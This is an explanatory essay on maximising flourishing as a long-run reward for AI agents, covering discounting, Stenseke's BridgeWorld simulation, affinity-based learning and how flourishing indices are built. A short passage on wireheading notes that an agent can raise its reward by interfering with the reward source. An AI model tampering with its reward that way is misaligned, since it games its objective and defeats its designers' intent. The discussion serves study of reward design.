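# Maximising flourishing over time: the problem of giving an AI a long-run moral objective

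## What it means to maximise flourishing over time

Eudaimonia is the Greek word that Aristotle and other ancient philosophers used for the good at which a human life aims. English translators have tried "happiness", "well-being" and "flourishing", but none fits exactly. Since the early 2000s a small number of researchers in machine ethics, the field concerned with building moral behaviour into machines, have proposed eudaimonia as a goal for artificial agents. The most explicit version of the proposal is a formula. The designer gives the agent a number at each moment for whatever the designer counts as flourishing, and trains it to make the sum of those numbers over time as large as possible.

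The formula combines an old account of living well with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error.

### Eudaimonia

*Nicomachean Ethics, Book I* opens by observing that every skill, action and choice seems to aim at some good, as medicine aims at health and shipbuilding at a ship. Aristotle then looks for the good at which a human life as a whole aims, using the idea of *ergon*, a thing's function or characteristic work. Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, gives the example of a knife. Its function is to cut, so its virtues are the qualities that let it cut well, such as sharpness and durability. The Greek word for this kind of excellence is *aretē*, usually translated as "virtue". In Berberich and Diepold's (2018) retelling of the argument in *The Virtuous Machine*, the distinguishing human capacity is reason,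 and a good life consists in using it excellently through right action.

In the *Eudemian Ethics* Aristotle adds that both the life and the virtue must be complete. Commentators disagree about whether complete virtue means ethical and intellectual virtue together or theoretical wisdom alone, so even the orthodox version leaves an AI's designers to decide which to use.

Modern philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of well-being in the standard way, into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. Derek Parfit set out this division in 1984, as *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* recounts. On a hedonist theory, the best life for someone is the one that makes them happiest. On a desire theory, it is the one that best fulfils their desires. On an objective list theory, certain things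 are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

Eudaimonia differs from both pleasure and satisfied preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Ethical Theory* describes ancient happiness as less a matter of feeling a certain way than of carrying out certain activities or functioning in a certain way. A retired surgeon who asks for and gets a drug that keeps him drowsy and content does well on a simple hedonist theory, because he feels good, and on a simple desire theory, because he has what he wants. On Aristotle's view he is hardly living a human life, because he isn't using the capacities that make a life human. Conversely, a woman who nurses a dying friend for a month may be living very well, even if she has little pleasure and few of her wishes are granted.

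### The objective, symbol by symbol

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent and its environment. The state is the situation at a given step. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a single number called the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the return is the sum of the rewards the agent receives while following the policy. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the return.

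The sum is usually discounted, meaning that each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a fixed factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1. Suppose plan A brings rewards of 5, 5 and 5 on three successive steps and plan B brings 1, 5 and 10. At γ = 0.9, plan A has a return of 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 = 13.55 and plan B has a slightly higher return of 1 + 4.5 + 8.1 = 13.6. At γ = 0.8, plan A has the higher return, 12.2 compared with 11.4.

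Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, puts flourishing into this framework and writes the best policy as

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\,\Phi(s_t, a_t)\;\Big|\;\pi\right]$$

It is easiest to read from the inside outwards.

- $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the agent's action at step $t$, where $t = 0$ is now.
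- $\Phi(s_t, a_t)$ is the eudaimonic reward, the number the agent receives at that step for what its designer counts as flourishing.
- $\gamma^{t}$ is the weight on that reward. It equals 1 now, γ at the next step, γ² at the step after, and so on.
- $\sum$ adds the weighted rewards from now on. The infinity sign means that the adding never stops.
- $\mathbb{E}[\,\cdot \mid \pi]$ takes the average over everything chance might bring, given that the agent follows policy π.
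- $\arg\max_{\pi}$ picks out, from all possible policies, the one for which this average is largest, and $\pi^{*}$ is the name for it.

The setup also assumes a set of possible states, a set of possible actions, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. Together these make up a Markov decision process, a model in which what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

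Stenseke defines the reward in two slightly different ways. In his list of ingredients, it depends on the current state, the action and the next state, but in the formula it depends only on the current state and the action. This makes no mathematical difference, since averaging over the possible next states turns the first kind of reward into the second, but it might matter ethically. Suppose two rescuers act identically in the same situation, but one's rope holds and the other's snaps. The first definition allows their rewards to differ, while the second gives them the same reward.

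Because the objective averages over returns, a policy that is certain to produce a return of 10 ranks equal to one that has an even chance of producing 0 or 20. Anyone who thinks a secure, modest life is better than an even gamble between a splendid life and a wretched one has to build that preference into Φ, because $\mathbb{E}$ adds no aversion to risk.

### Horizons and the length of a step

The choices of Φ, γ and the point at which the sum stops all involve ethical judgements.

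With a finite horizon T, only the next T rewards count. With an infinite horizon, something must keep the sum from growing without limit. If one policy brings a reward of 1 at every step for ever and another brings 2, both undiscounted sums are infinite, and the formula cannot rank the second policy above the first. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a discount factor strictly below 1 to avoid such infinite sums. Stenseke's definition also allows γ to equal 1, which is safe with a finite horizon but not, in general, with the infinite sum he then writes.

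Daswani and Leike also show that adding a constant $d$ to every reward raises the value of a history by $d/(1-\gamma)$. An endless stream of 1s is therefore worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, as much as 10 undiscounted steps when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the agent's effective horizon, a rough measure of the span within which most of the weight falls. At γ = 0.99, the first hundred steps carry about 63 per cent of the weight, and later steps carry the rest.

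How much time these figures represent depends on the length of a step. In the table, γ stays at 0.99 and only the step length varies.

| Length of one step | Effective horizon | Weight on a reward one year away |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 100 hours, about four days | below 10⁻³⁸ |
| One day | 100 days | about 0.026 |
| One month | 100 months, a little over eight years | about 0.89 |
| One year | 100 years | 0.99 |

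Two designers could both report γ = 0.99, yet one agent would have an outlook of four days and the other a century if their time steps differ in length. To convert a yearly discount factor to a daily one while keeping the same attitude to time, the designer takes the 365th root, $\gamma_{\text{day}} = \gamma_{\text{year}}^{1/365}$. A yearly factor of 0.99 becomes a daily factor of about 0.99997, which is what an agent that acts once a day needs for a hundred-year outlook.

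Discounting matters more for eudaimonia than for most goals, because eudaimonia concerns the goodness of a complete life. An agent that acts daily with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 gives a person's condition a year from now about a fortieth of the weight of her condition today, so it can hardly be maximising the goodness of her life as a whole.

### What Φ can stand for

"Eudaimonic reward" is ambiguous. Whose eudaimonia does the number measure? Picture a robot that keeps an elderly man company.

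Φ might measure how well the robot performs its own role. This reading is closest to Aristotle's example of the knife. Stenseke argued in 2021 that a companion robot in elderly care and a self-driving car should not have the same virtues, because they serve different purposes and face different problems. On this reading, the companion robot earns reward by being a good companion, for example by being patient, truthful and quick to notice when something is wrong.

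Φ might instead measure the flourishing of the people the robot affects. Role excellence and human flourishing will often rise together, but not always. The man may decline from an illness that no companion could have slowed. He may thrive because his daughter has moved back to town, and the robot will be rewarded for it. Or he may stop ringing his daughter because the robot is such good company, in which case the robot is doing its job well but the job is badly defined.

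Berberich and Diepold shift between these two readings. They start from the machine's own *aretē*, reasoning that a machine with a capacity for reason would plausibly have its excellence in using that capacity, yet when they discuss the reward signal they quote Aristotle on aiming at what is best for man. They also claim that a machine programmed to pursue eudaimonia would not be prone to wireheading, the direct stimulation of a reward centre, because eudaimonia is successful conduct and not a pleasant state. But whatever eudaimonia is, the learning algorithm receives a number, and an agent that can raise that number by interfering with its source has a reason to do so. Their conclusion would follow only if Φ tracked successful conduct itself, and they call the exact specification of a eudaimonic reward signal the major challenge for their approach.

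Daswani and Leike argue that a robot's happiness is distinct from the reward it collects, so a high return does not necessarily mean a happy robot. They treat reward as the counterpart of pleasure. Their main argument is formal. Adding a large positive constant to every reward the agent will ever receive leaves the same policies best, by the same margins. If happiness were reward, this would make the agent far happier even though its problem had not changed in any way that matters.

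They propose that happiness is the gap between how things turn out and how the agent expected them to turn out:

$$\text{happiness}_t = r_t + \gamma\,\hat{V}(h') - \hat{V}(h)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward just received, $\hat{V}$ is the agent's estimate of discounted future rewards, and $h$ and $h'$ are its history before and after the step. In a Markov decision process this quantity is the temporal difference error, which many learning algorithms use to correct their estimates. Daswani and Leike give the example of Mary, an air passenger who gets a free drink and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a better reward than she expected, but the news lowers her estimate of future rewards by much more, so she is unhappy.

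On this definition, an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, because nothing surprises it on average. This holds for every policy, so an agent that maximises Φ perfectly would be no happier in expectation than one that knows its world equally well but acts badly. An agent could make itself happier by fixing its estimate below the worst possible return. Every step would then be a pleasant surprise, but the agent would take no sensible actions. Daswani and Leike conclude that an agent which explicitly tries to maximise its own happiness is no longer a reinforcement learner.

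The human data support Daswani and Leike's case less strongly than their formal argument does. Daswani and Leike fitted their definition of happiness to data from a smartphone experiment in which 18,420 people took gambles and rated their happiness as they went. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.56 on average, against 0.59 for a model that equates happiness with accumulated reward, and they call the analysis inconclusive. Their definition may well be wrong about people, but the distinction between what an agent should maximise and what would make it happy still holds, because the first concerns its conduct and the second its welfare. For the question of welfare, they suggest fixing the learning algorithm and asking which environment would make it happy.

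### How the idea developed

The eudaimonist approach began with role excellence. Stenseke traces it to a 2001 paper by Coleman, who wanted artificial agents to have their own "android arete" instead of a copy of the human kind, which emphasises contemplation and wisdom. Coleman held that all of an agent's actions aim at a single end and defined the virtues as the character traits that foster it. A designer can therefore test a proposed virtue by checking whether it serves that end, without first having to find a virtuous person.

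In *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2*, Rodriguez and Watkins (2009) approached flourishing from the perspective of the people affected. They called their subject "computational eudaemonics" and wanted recommender systems, the software that suggests books, films or partners, to become "eudaemonic systems" that steer individuals towards the activities, places and people that suit their nature. The most ambitious version would meet a need before the person felt it. The paper ends with the thought that the perfect life "is not an aspiration, but a well-computed path". An Aristotelian would object that living well consists in exercising practical reason, which a life computed by someone else leaves out. Rodriguez and Watkins partly concede this earlier in the paper, where they describe a flourishing life as one in which people meet their needs through an active process.

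Berberich and Diepold explicitly brought reinforcement learning into the discussion in 2018. They could not specify the eudaimonic reward directly, so they proposed inferring it from the behaviour of moral exemplars through inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding the reward function that best explains someone's behaviour. Stenseke replied in 2021 that people may disagree severely about who counts as an exemplar and why. He suggested that designers state the end themselves, treat eudaimonia as the reward function, and let the agent learn whichever dispositions serve it. In a 2022 paper, he presented the formula above and agents trained in a small simulated world.

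By 2026 the discussion had moved from single agents to the effects of AI on whole populations. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group with members at Oxford and several leading AI companies, calls for systems that actively support human flourishing but warns against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) argues that flourishing should be a primary success criterion for AI and writes it into an objective function, but denies that its measure is a ready-made universal reward.

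## Agents that have been trained on a eudaimonic reward

The formula for maximising flourishing came with a working program, in which Stenseke simulated a small world of agents that learn from a eudaimonic reward and counted how many died. Other researchers, both before and since, have used different methods to build well-being or virtue into learning agents, most recently in a 2026 study based on a board game about a couple.

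### From situation to lesson

Stenseke's agent goes through six steps each time it faces a moral choice. Suppose it hears another agent calling from the water.

1. The input network classifies the situation and passes it to the virtue it calls for, in this case courage.
2. The virtue network turns the situation into a choice. In the simplest version it is a single artificial neuron with two possible outputs, such as "help" and "ignore".
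3. The agent acts.
4. The outcome network classifies what happened next.
5. The eudaimonic reward system scores that outcome.
6. The learning system strengthens the virtue behind the act if the score went up and weakens it if the score went down. Stenseke names this part after *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom.

The scoring separates the e-type, which is the value or goal the agent pursues, from the e-value, which is how much of it the agent has obtained. If the e-type is to gain praise and avoid blame, each compliment raises the e-value and each reproach lowers it. The designer chooses the e-type, and it stays fixed throughout the experiments.

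The design allows large neural networks, but the agents in the experiment are much simpler. Each agent has three virtues, each represented by a number between −1 (deficiency) and +1 (excess), after Aristotle's idea that a virtue is a mean between two vices. Courage runs from cowardice to recklessness, and generosity from selfishness to selflessness. Honesty runs from deceit to truthfulness, which Stenseke admits is unconventional, since Aristotle placed truthfulness between boasting and understatement. Only one virtue handles each kind of request, so an agent never has to choose between being honest and being kind.

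### BridgeWorld

The simulated world, BridgeWorld, has a central island where 100 agents live and four outer islands, only one of which has food at any time. The food moves every fourth day. Each day every agent crosses a bridge, with a one in ten chance of falling into the sea. If it has picked the right island, it collects 1.25 units of food. It then goes home and eats 1 unit. An agent with less than 1 unit in reserve at mealtime starves. An agent that guesses on the day the food moves, and knows the right island for the next three days, gathers on average only about 4.06 units over the four days and eats 4.

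Agents can help or harm each other in three ways:

- **Food location.** An agent that doesn't know where the food is can ask another agent at random. If the other agent's honesty is above zero, it shares what it knows. If its honesty is below zero, it names a wrong island.
- **Begging.** A hungry agent can beg from another agent, which gives up 1.25 units if its generosity is above zero.
- **Rescue.** An agent in the water calls to those who crossed the same bridge that day, one after another, until someone attempts a rescue or everyone has refused. For each fall the simulation draws a stream level between −1 and +1, and a passer-by attempts the rescue if its courage exceeds that level. A second random number decides the result. If it is above the stream level both agents survive, and if it is below both drown.

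When an agent dies, a newcomer replaces it. The newcomer's virtue values are the average of two randomly chosen agents' values, except in 5 per cent of cases, when they are random.

Stenseke compared three e-types. For the selfish type, Φ falls when the agent attempts a rescue or gives food away, rises when it refuses, and is unaffected by honesty. For the praise/blame type, Φ depends on the reactions of other agents, who praise truth-telling, rescuing and sharing and blame the opposites. The selfish/selfless type combines self-interest with concern for others. In some runs, agents could also learn from moral exemplars. The simulation pairs an agent with another at random, and the first copies all of the second's virtue values if they have the same e-type and the second has a higher e-value.

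Stenseke writes that agents beg more readily the hungrier and more selfish they are, but his formula for begging multiplies hunger by (generosity + 1)/2, which is zero for a completely selfish agent. If the program follows the formula, completely selfish agents never beg.

### Which populations survived

Stenseke gave each population a single e-type, ran it for 1,000 simulated days, and repeated each condition ten times. A comparison group had no reward and no learning, so its virtues changed only when agents died and were replaced.

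| Condition | Mean death rate | Standard deviation | Deaths per day among 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 2.452 | 0.508 | 12.3 |
| Selfish | 3.037 | 0.257 | 15.2 |
| Selfish, with exemplars | 4.076 | 0.913 | 20.4 |
| Praise/blame | 2.218 | 0.042 | 11.1 |
| Praise/blame, with exemplars | 2.286 | 0.075 | 11.4 |
| Selfish/selfless | 1.843 | 0.033 | 9.2 |
| Selfish/selfless, with exemplars | 1.803 | 0.026 | 9.0 |

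The last column multiplies the death rate by five, because Stenseke divides deaths per day by five to make his graphs easier to compare. The means in his table must also be divided by five, since a selfish population must lose at least ten agents a day. About ten fall into the sea each day, and the population rescues none of them.

The hybrid did best and the selfish type did worst. Copying exemplars helped the hybrid slightly, hurt the praise/blame type slightly and severely hurt the selfish type. The e-type determines which agent counts as an exemplar, and among selfish agents it is whoever has gained most by refusing. Copying may also have done harm by spreading dishonesty. The selfish reward doesn't affect honesty, but copying transfers all three virtues together, so a selfish population could become uniformly dishonest by accident and starve. The large spread between runs is consistent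 with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

In the praise/blame condition, agents earned praise for courage, generosity and honesty. Stenseke was surprised that they did only marginally better than agents that learned nothing. The gap of 0.234 is less than half the standard deviation of the no-learning runs, so with ten runs per condition it could be chance. He attributes the result to praise encouraging reckless self-sacrifice in a ruthless environment. Without learning, the most self-sacrificing agents die early and leave fewer descendants. In one no-learning run, average courage ended at −0.45 and average generosity at −0.28.

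The rescue rules make it possible to check this explanation with some arithmetic. Suppose the simulation draws both random numbers evenly from the range −1 to +1. At stream level $s$, a rescue attempt fails with probability $(1+s)/2$ and then costs two lives, so it costs $1+s$ lives on average. Doing nothing costs one life. An attempt therefore saves lives on balance only when $s$ is below zero. If every agent has courage $c$ and someone is always within call, the expected number of deaths per fall is

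$$D(c) = 1 - \frac{1-c^{2}}{4}$$

The average number of deaths per fall is lowest at $c = 0$, the mean between cowardice and recklessness, where it is 0.75. It rises to 1 at both $c = -1$ and $c = +1$. A population that always attempts a rescue loses as many agents at the bridges as one that never does, because its failed rescues cancel out its successful ones. At $c = -0.45$, the average for agents that don't learn, there are about 0.80 deaths per fall. If praise pushes courage up towards +1, praise/blame agents do worse at the bridges than agents that learn nothing, and they have to make up the difference by sharing food and telling the truth about where it is. With about ten falls a day, even perfect judgement would leave seven or eight drownings, so the hybrid's nine deaths from all causes is close to the best possible.

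Agents in BridgeWorld cannot observe the death rate, and their rewards do not depend on it. A selfish agent that refuses every request does exactly what its Φ rewards. The experiment therefore ranks e-types by how well they keep a population alive, not by whether agents succeed by their own standard. Stenseke concedes that the death rate is a crude utilitarian measure that could hide losses of equality, freedom, respect or justice.

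### The objective and the learning rule

Stenseke's general model includes a discount factor γ. His formula for the experiment omits it, which is equivalent to setting γ to 1, so a reward in a thousand days counts as much as one today. The learning rule, however, doesn't estimate future rewards. After an agent responds to a request, the program checks whether the response raised or lowered the agent's e-value and adjusts the relevant virtue based only on the direction of that change, with a learning rate of 0.1. The program therefore behaves as if γ were 0.

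The difference matters most for praise-seekers. Suppose an agent gets one unit of praise for attempting a rescue and one unit of blame for ignoring the call, and expects to collect $k$ more units of praise if it lives, where $k$ depends on how much of the future it takes into account. At stream level $s$, attempting the rescue is worth $1 + k(1-s)/2$ and ignoring the call is worth $k - 1$, so the agent should attempt the rescue only when $s < 4/k - 1$. An agent that looks no further than the present has $k = 0$ and recklessly attempts every rescue. With $k = 4$, the agent shows good judgement, attempting rescues only when the stream level is below zero, the point at which they stop saving lives on balance. With $k = 40$, it is cowardly and stays on the bridge unless the water is almost calm.

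Looking further ahead would make less difference to selfish agents. Under BridgeWorld's rules, agents don't remember who refused them, so refusing a beggar today doesn't make anyone less likely to help tomorrow. Even a selfish agent that maximised the full sum would have almost no reason to share.

Longer spans of time affect the simulation in two other ways. Exemplar copying compares the e-values agents have built up over their lives so far, so it favours traits that have repeatedly raised them. Replacement draws parents from the population, so agents that survive longer have more chances to pass on their virtues, whatever their Φ. Nothing else in the program connects an act to its distant effects. Lives are also short, averaging about eleven days at nine deaths a day among 100 agents, and about five days in the selfish population with exemplars.

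The update rule may also train courage in the wrong direction. As Stenseke describes it, an increase in e-value moves a virtue's value further from zero. This works for honesty and generosity, because the sign of the value determines the act. But an agent with courage of −0.3 will still attempt a rescue in very calm water, and if the others praise it for this, a literal reading of the rule makes it more timid. The learning function also receives the act and the stream level as inputs, so the program itself may avoid the problem.

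### Consequentialism in disguise?

Because outcomes train the virtues, a critic could call the model consequentialism with learning added. Stenseke raises this objection himself and replies that outcomes guide the learning, but the agent's character produces its actions. An agent on the bridge attempts a rescue if its courage exceeds the stream level, without working out the consequences.

That is a fair description of how the agent decides, but it doesn't answer the objection. Many consequentialists also think people should develop good dispositions instead of calculating at every turn, provided those dispositions lead to better results. They differ from virtue ethicists over why a disposition is good, and in Stenseke's model a disposition is good because it raises e-value. Aristotelians see a closer connection between virtue and eudaimonia. Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022) write in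 *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* that a virtuous person doesn't practise the virtues for the sake of eudaimonia, because the two are sides of the same coin. In BridgeWorld, however, a selfish agent can reach a high e-value without any of the three virtues.

The experiment is less consequentialist than the critic supposes in one respect. The selfish reward falls whenever the agent attempts a rescue, even if the attempt succeeds and nobody is hurt. Because the reward depends on the type of act, it is closer to a rule against taking risks for others than to a measure of results.

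Stenseke favours a hybrid of the main ethical theories for designing moral machines, and doesn't claim that virtue ethics is better than its rivals. His doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025), combines the virtue papers with a later paper on the problems of using normative ethics in machine design. It argues that developers should start from the human practices in which a machine will operate.

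### Foraging for well-being

*Hedonic and Eudaimonic Well-being Based Reward for Intrinsic Motivated Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gao, 2016) describes an earlier experiment with foraging agents that can perceive only a limited part of their surroundings. Their reward combines a hedonic feature and a eudaimonic feature, which both assess the agent's well-being from its history in the environment. Gao optimised the relative weight of the two features and compared the resulting agents with standard ones rewarded for fitness. The "happier" agents performed better in several foraging scenarios.

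This is useful evidence that a reward can work better when it differs from the designer's measure of success. A likely reason is that well-being features give more frequent feedback to an agent that sees little of its world and would learn slowly from fitness alone. But an agent that forages better because of a eudaimonic feature hasn't been shown to flourish. Eudaimonia is used here to improve performance, whereas in the formula for maximising flourishing it is the goal.

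### Putting the virtue outside the reward

Researchers at the University of Agder in Norway have tried to make agents less dependent on the reward. In their approach, affinity-based reinforcement learning, the designer specifies how often the agent should choose each action, and training penalises the agent for straying from those proportions. Vishwanath and Omlin (2026), in *Fog of Love*, compare the preferred proportions to a role model. The agent has to balance the role model's habits against what the environment rewards. In simplified notation, the objective is

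$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L, \qquad L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(p_j - q_j\big)^{2}$$

where $R$ is the ordinary reward, $M$ is the number of available actions, $p_j$ is the probability that the agent takes action $j$, $q_j$ is the designer's preferred probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the designer prefers probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for three actions and the agent currently uses 0.32, 0.05 and 0.63. Then $L$ is about 0.17. With λ = 5 the penalty is about 0.84, which an attractive reward could outweigh. With λ = 1,000 it is about 167, and the role model wins almost every time.

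In 2022, Vishwanath and colleagues proposed training such agents in role-playing games with moral dilemmas. They were especially interested in games where the moral stakes emerge gradually. In *Papers, Please*, the player is an immigration officer who checks travellers' documents for a salary. After about 30 travellers, a spy asks to be let in, and decisions that seemed harmless at the time later help determine the country's fate.

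The first agent trained on a version of this game faced a narrower problem. It earned money for processing people correctly, could accept bribes, and had to choose between feeding its family and heating their home. With suitable affinities, it learned to refuse bribes and to feed the family whenever possible while still saving money. Vishwanath and Omlin acknowledge that the study resolved only one dilemma and gave the agent few actions. Other researchers had used affinities to fit investment recommendations to a client's age, personality and appetite for risk. A later version let the preferred actions depend on the agent's situation.

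### Fog of Love

*Fog of Love* is a board game in which two players pursue private goals while trying to keep their relationship going. Vishwanath and Omlin turned it into a training environment with 100 scenes per episode. In each scene, both agents choose at the same time from three options, which can raise or lower their scores for discipline, curiosity, extraversion, sensitivity, gentleness and sincerity. Each agent has its own target scores, hidden from its partner. Both also need to reach 30 points of "satisfaction", which typically rises when they choose the same option and falls when they don't.

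The baseline agents used a standard multi-agent method in which each agent learns its own policy and a shared network estimates how good the actions are. They reached 39 per cent of their goals overall, meeting about half of their personal targets but reaching the satisfaction goal only 8 per cent of the time. Adding affinities improved the success rate in almost every condition. In the table, goal error is the total distance from the goals an agent missed, and the test score is the average reward it collected.

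| Affinity of the two agents | Success rate | Goal error | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.39 | 77.73 | 29.69 |
| Equal weight on all three options | 0.57 | 26.38 | 34.79 |
| Both favour option 2 | 0.69 | 17.55 | 23.7 |
| Both favour gentleness | 0.63 | 30.47 | 31.45 |
| Both favour satisfaction | 0.65 | 13.13 | −8.02 |

When Vishwanath and Omlin gave both agents an affinity for a single trait, the agents reached their target for that trait 98 or 99 per cent of the time. They call this the most significant result of the study. When one agent had to pursue all six traits and its partner had no affinities, the success rate was 98 per cent if the first player had the six traits and 86 per cent if the second did. They suggest that conflicts between traits caused the lower rate, but such conflicts don't explain why the first player did so much better at the same task.

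The highest success rate in the study came from two agents that both favoured option 2. The environment fills the options at random, so option 2 has no moral content. Favouring it helped the agents make the same choice, and their success shows that the game rewards this coordination. A high overall success rate is therefore poor evidence of virtue.

The trait scores also need careful interpretation, because an agent's target for gentleness may be negative. An affinity for gentleness then makes the agent choose harsher options until it reaches the target. Vishwanath and Omlin defend their use of "virtue" by appealing to the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that virtues belong to social practices, as strategic imagination belongs to chess. They also stress that they mean virtue in a functional sense that differs from the human one. Even so, most people would hesitate to call an agent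 virtuous for reaching a level of harshness set by the game.

The results for the agents that favoured satisfaction show how poorly a reward can measure the goals it stands for. These agents reached the satisfaction goal 95 per cent of the time and did about as well as the baseline on their personal targets, yet their average test score was negative. In Vishwanath and Omlin's worked example, two agents choose different options, each suited to its own targets. Both receive a reward of +1, although their satisfaction drops by three points. The reward alone therefore gives an agent little incentive to avoid that loss. Making the agents cooperate this reliably required a penalty strength of λ = 1,000, compared with 5 for the personal traits.

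Unlike the BridgeWorld program, this one learns from a discounted sum, with γ = 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of 20 scenes in a 100-scene episode. In the first scene, a reward in the last scene counts about 0.6 per cent as much as an immediate one, even though the agents pass or fail on their final totals. Vishwanath and Omlin varied the affinities and λ but kept γ fixed, so we can't tell from their results whether agents with a longer horizon would have looked after the relationship without the extra penalty.

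The training environment also lacks most of the long-term structure that made *Papers, Please* attractive for training agents. Vishwanath and Omlin left out the game's chapters and dramatic elements, and the program generates every scene at random. A choice in scene 10 changes the running scores, but it can't close off an opportunity or create a new dilemma in scene 80.

None of these experiments tests whether an agent will give up flourishing now for more of it much later. BridgeWorld's learning rule ignores later rewards, Gao compared reward features rather than time horizons, and the *Fog of Love* study used a single discount factor. None of them measured human flourishing either. A direct test of the trade-off could be fairly simple, though BridgeWorld's agents would first have to live longer than eleven days. The experimenter could add a crop that takes 30 days to ripen and feeds everyone,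 then vary the discount factor γ to see which agents plant it.

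## Turning the parts of a good life into one number

An agent can maximise human flourishing only if it has a number for how well people are doing. To produce that number, a designer has to choose which parts of life count, what evidence to collect about each, what scale to record it on, how much weight to give each part, how to combine the parts into one person's score, and how to combine many people's scores. An error in any of these choices becomes part of the agent's goal.

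### Which parts of life count

The main attempts to measure flourishing for AI start from a list by Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard. He defines flourishing as the extent to which every part of a person's life is good, including the circumstances they live in. According to *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures*, he names five main domains: happiness (including satisfaction with life), health of body and mind, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close relationships. He adds financial and material security as a means of sustaining the other five. VanderWeele claims that all six are arguably part of what people mean by flourishing, but not that the list is complete. His questionnaire has two questions for each domain, which people answer on a scale from 0 to 10.

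Other psychologists divide a good life differently. Carol Ryff's six components of psychological well-being are purpose in life, personal growth, self-acceptance, positive relations with others, autonomy and environmental mastery. Martin Seligman's PERMA list has positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. Only relationships and meaning or purpose appear on all three lists. The differences matter to a maximiser, although Ruan and colleagues, who proposed flourishing as a success criterion for AI, stress the overlap. For example, only Ryff lists autonomy, so an assistant that takes over a man's diary, diet and savings might raise his scores in all six of VanderWeele's domains while he makes fewer and fewer of his own decisions.

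Ruan and colleagues also write that people in nearly every culture studied value VanderWeele's domains. They cite *The Global Flourishing Study*, an annual survey of more than 200,000 people in 22 countries, planned to run for five years. The survey is good evidence of how people in many cultures rate their lives, but weaker evidence that they value the same things, since a Nigerian and a Swede can both rate their sense of purpose without agreeing on how much purpose matters.

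Coefficient alpha is the usual measure of how closely people's answers to different questions rise and fall together, and it approaches 1 as they do so more closely. For the study's twelve questions, *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* reports an alpha of 0.88 overall, ranging from 0.75 in Nigeria to 0.94 in Japan, so a single total probably summarises Japanese answers better than Nigerian ones. But when alpha is high, several questions may be measuring the same thing. In a survey of 1,217 Korean adults, *Validating the Korean versions of the flourish index* found that happiness, mental health and meaning clustered closely. An index that weights every question equally may therefore count a general sense of well-being several times and friendship only once.

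Adding or removing a domain can change a comparison between groups. *A cross-sectional analysis of male versus female flourishing* found that men scored 0.07 points higher than women on the six-domain index but only 0.02 points higher without the financial questions. If each index is a simple average of its questions, men's advantage on the two financial questions averaged about 0.3 points. Both overall gaps are tiny, but most of the larger one comes from the financial questions, which measure something VanderWeele counts as a means.

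### From evidence to a score

Surveys are too slow and expensive for tracking the effects of a fast-changing technology, so Ruan and colleagues want to combine them with records such as sickness absence, volunteering and divorce rates. Many of these records are hard to interpret. For example, more employees may use a counselling service because they are in greater distress or because it has become easier to reach. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge this and ask analysts to read such figures in context. But whoever writes a reward function has to decide in advance whether more counselling raises or lowers the score.

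Changing the rule for combining domains can reverse a ranking. Suppose one person scores 90 out of 100 in five domains and 10 in relationships, while another scores 65 in all six. The arithmetic mean, which adds the six scores and divides by six, puts the first person ahead, at about 76.7 to 65. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the sixth root, puts the second person ahead, at 65 to about 62.4.

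| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 90 in five domains, 10 in the sixth | 76.7 | 62.4 |
| 65 in all six domains | 65 | 65 |

The arithmetic mean, in which a point added to any score counts the same, ranks the lopsided life higher. The geometric mean ranks the balanced life higher because it gives equal percentage changes equal weight, so raising a score from 10 to 20 counts as much as raising another from 45 to 90.

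A ranking by geometric mean also depends on where the scale begins. Adding 10 points to every score changes the profiles to 100 in five domains with 20 in the sixth, and 75 in all six. The geometric means are then 76.5 and 75, so the lopsided life now ranks higher. Adding a constant to every score never changes a ranking by arithmetic mean. A designer who uses the geometric mean therefore needs a scale on which zero means the good is entirely absent, and a 0 on a friendship questionnaire probably does not mean that.

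Weights matter as much. If relationships have weight $w$ and the other five domains share the rest, the lopsided profile has a weighted arithmetic mean of $90 - 80w$, which exceeds 65 only when $w$ is below about 0.31. Someone who thinks relationships make up a third of a good life should therefore prefer the balanced profile, even when using the arithmetic mean.

### Return on Flourishing

Ruan and colleagues make the most complete attempt to turn such choices into an objective for AI. They describe each person, organisation or other entity by a "Flourishing State Vector", a list of six scores for physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Character, which VanderWeele treats as a separate domain, appears mainly as "moral orientation" and self-rated "moral agency" under spiritual well-being, which an Aristotelian would find a strange place for virtue.

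They then define aggregate flourishing, $F$, in two ways:

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\omega_i F_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad F = \sum_{j=1}^{6}\omega_j D_j$$

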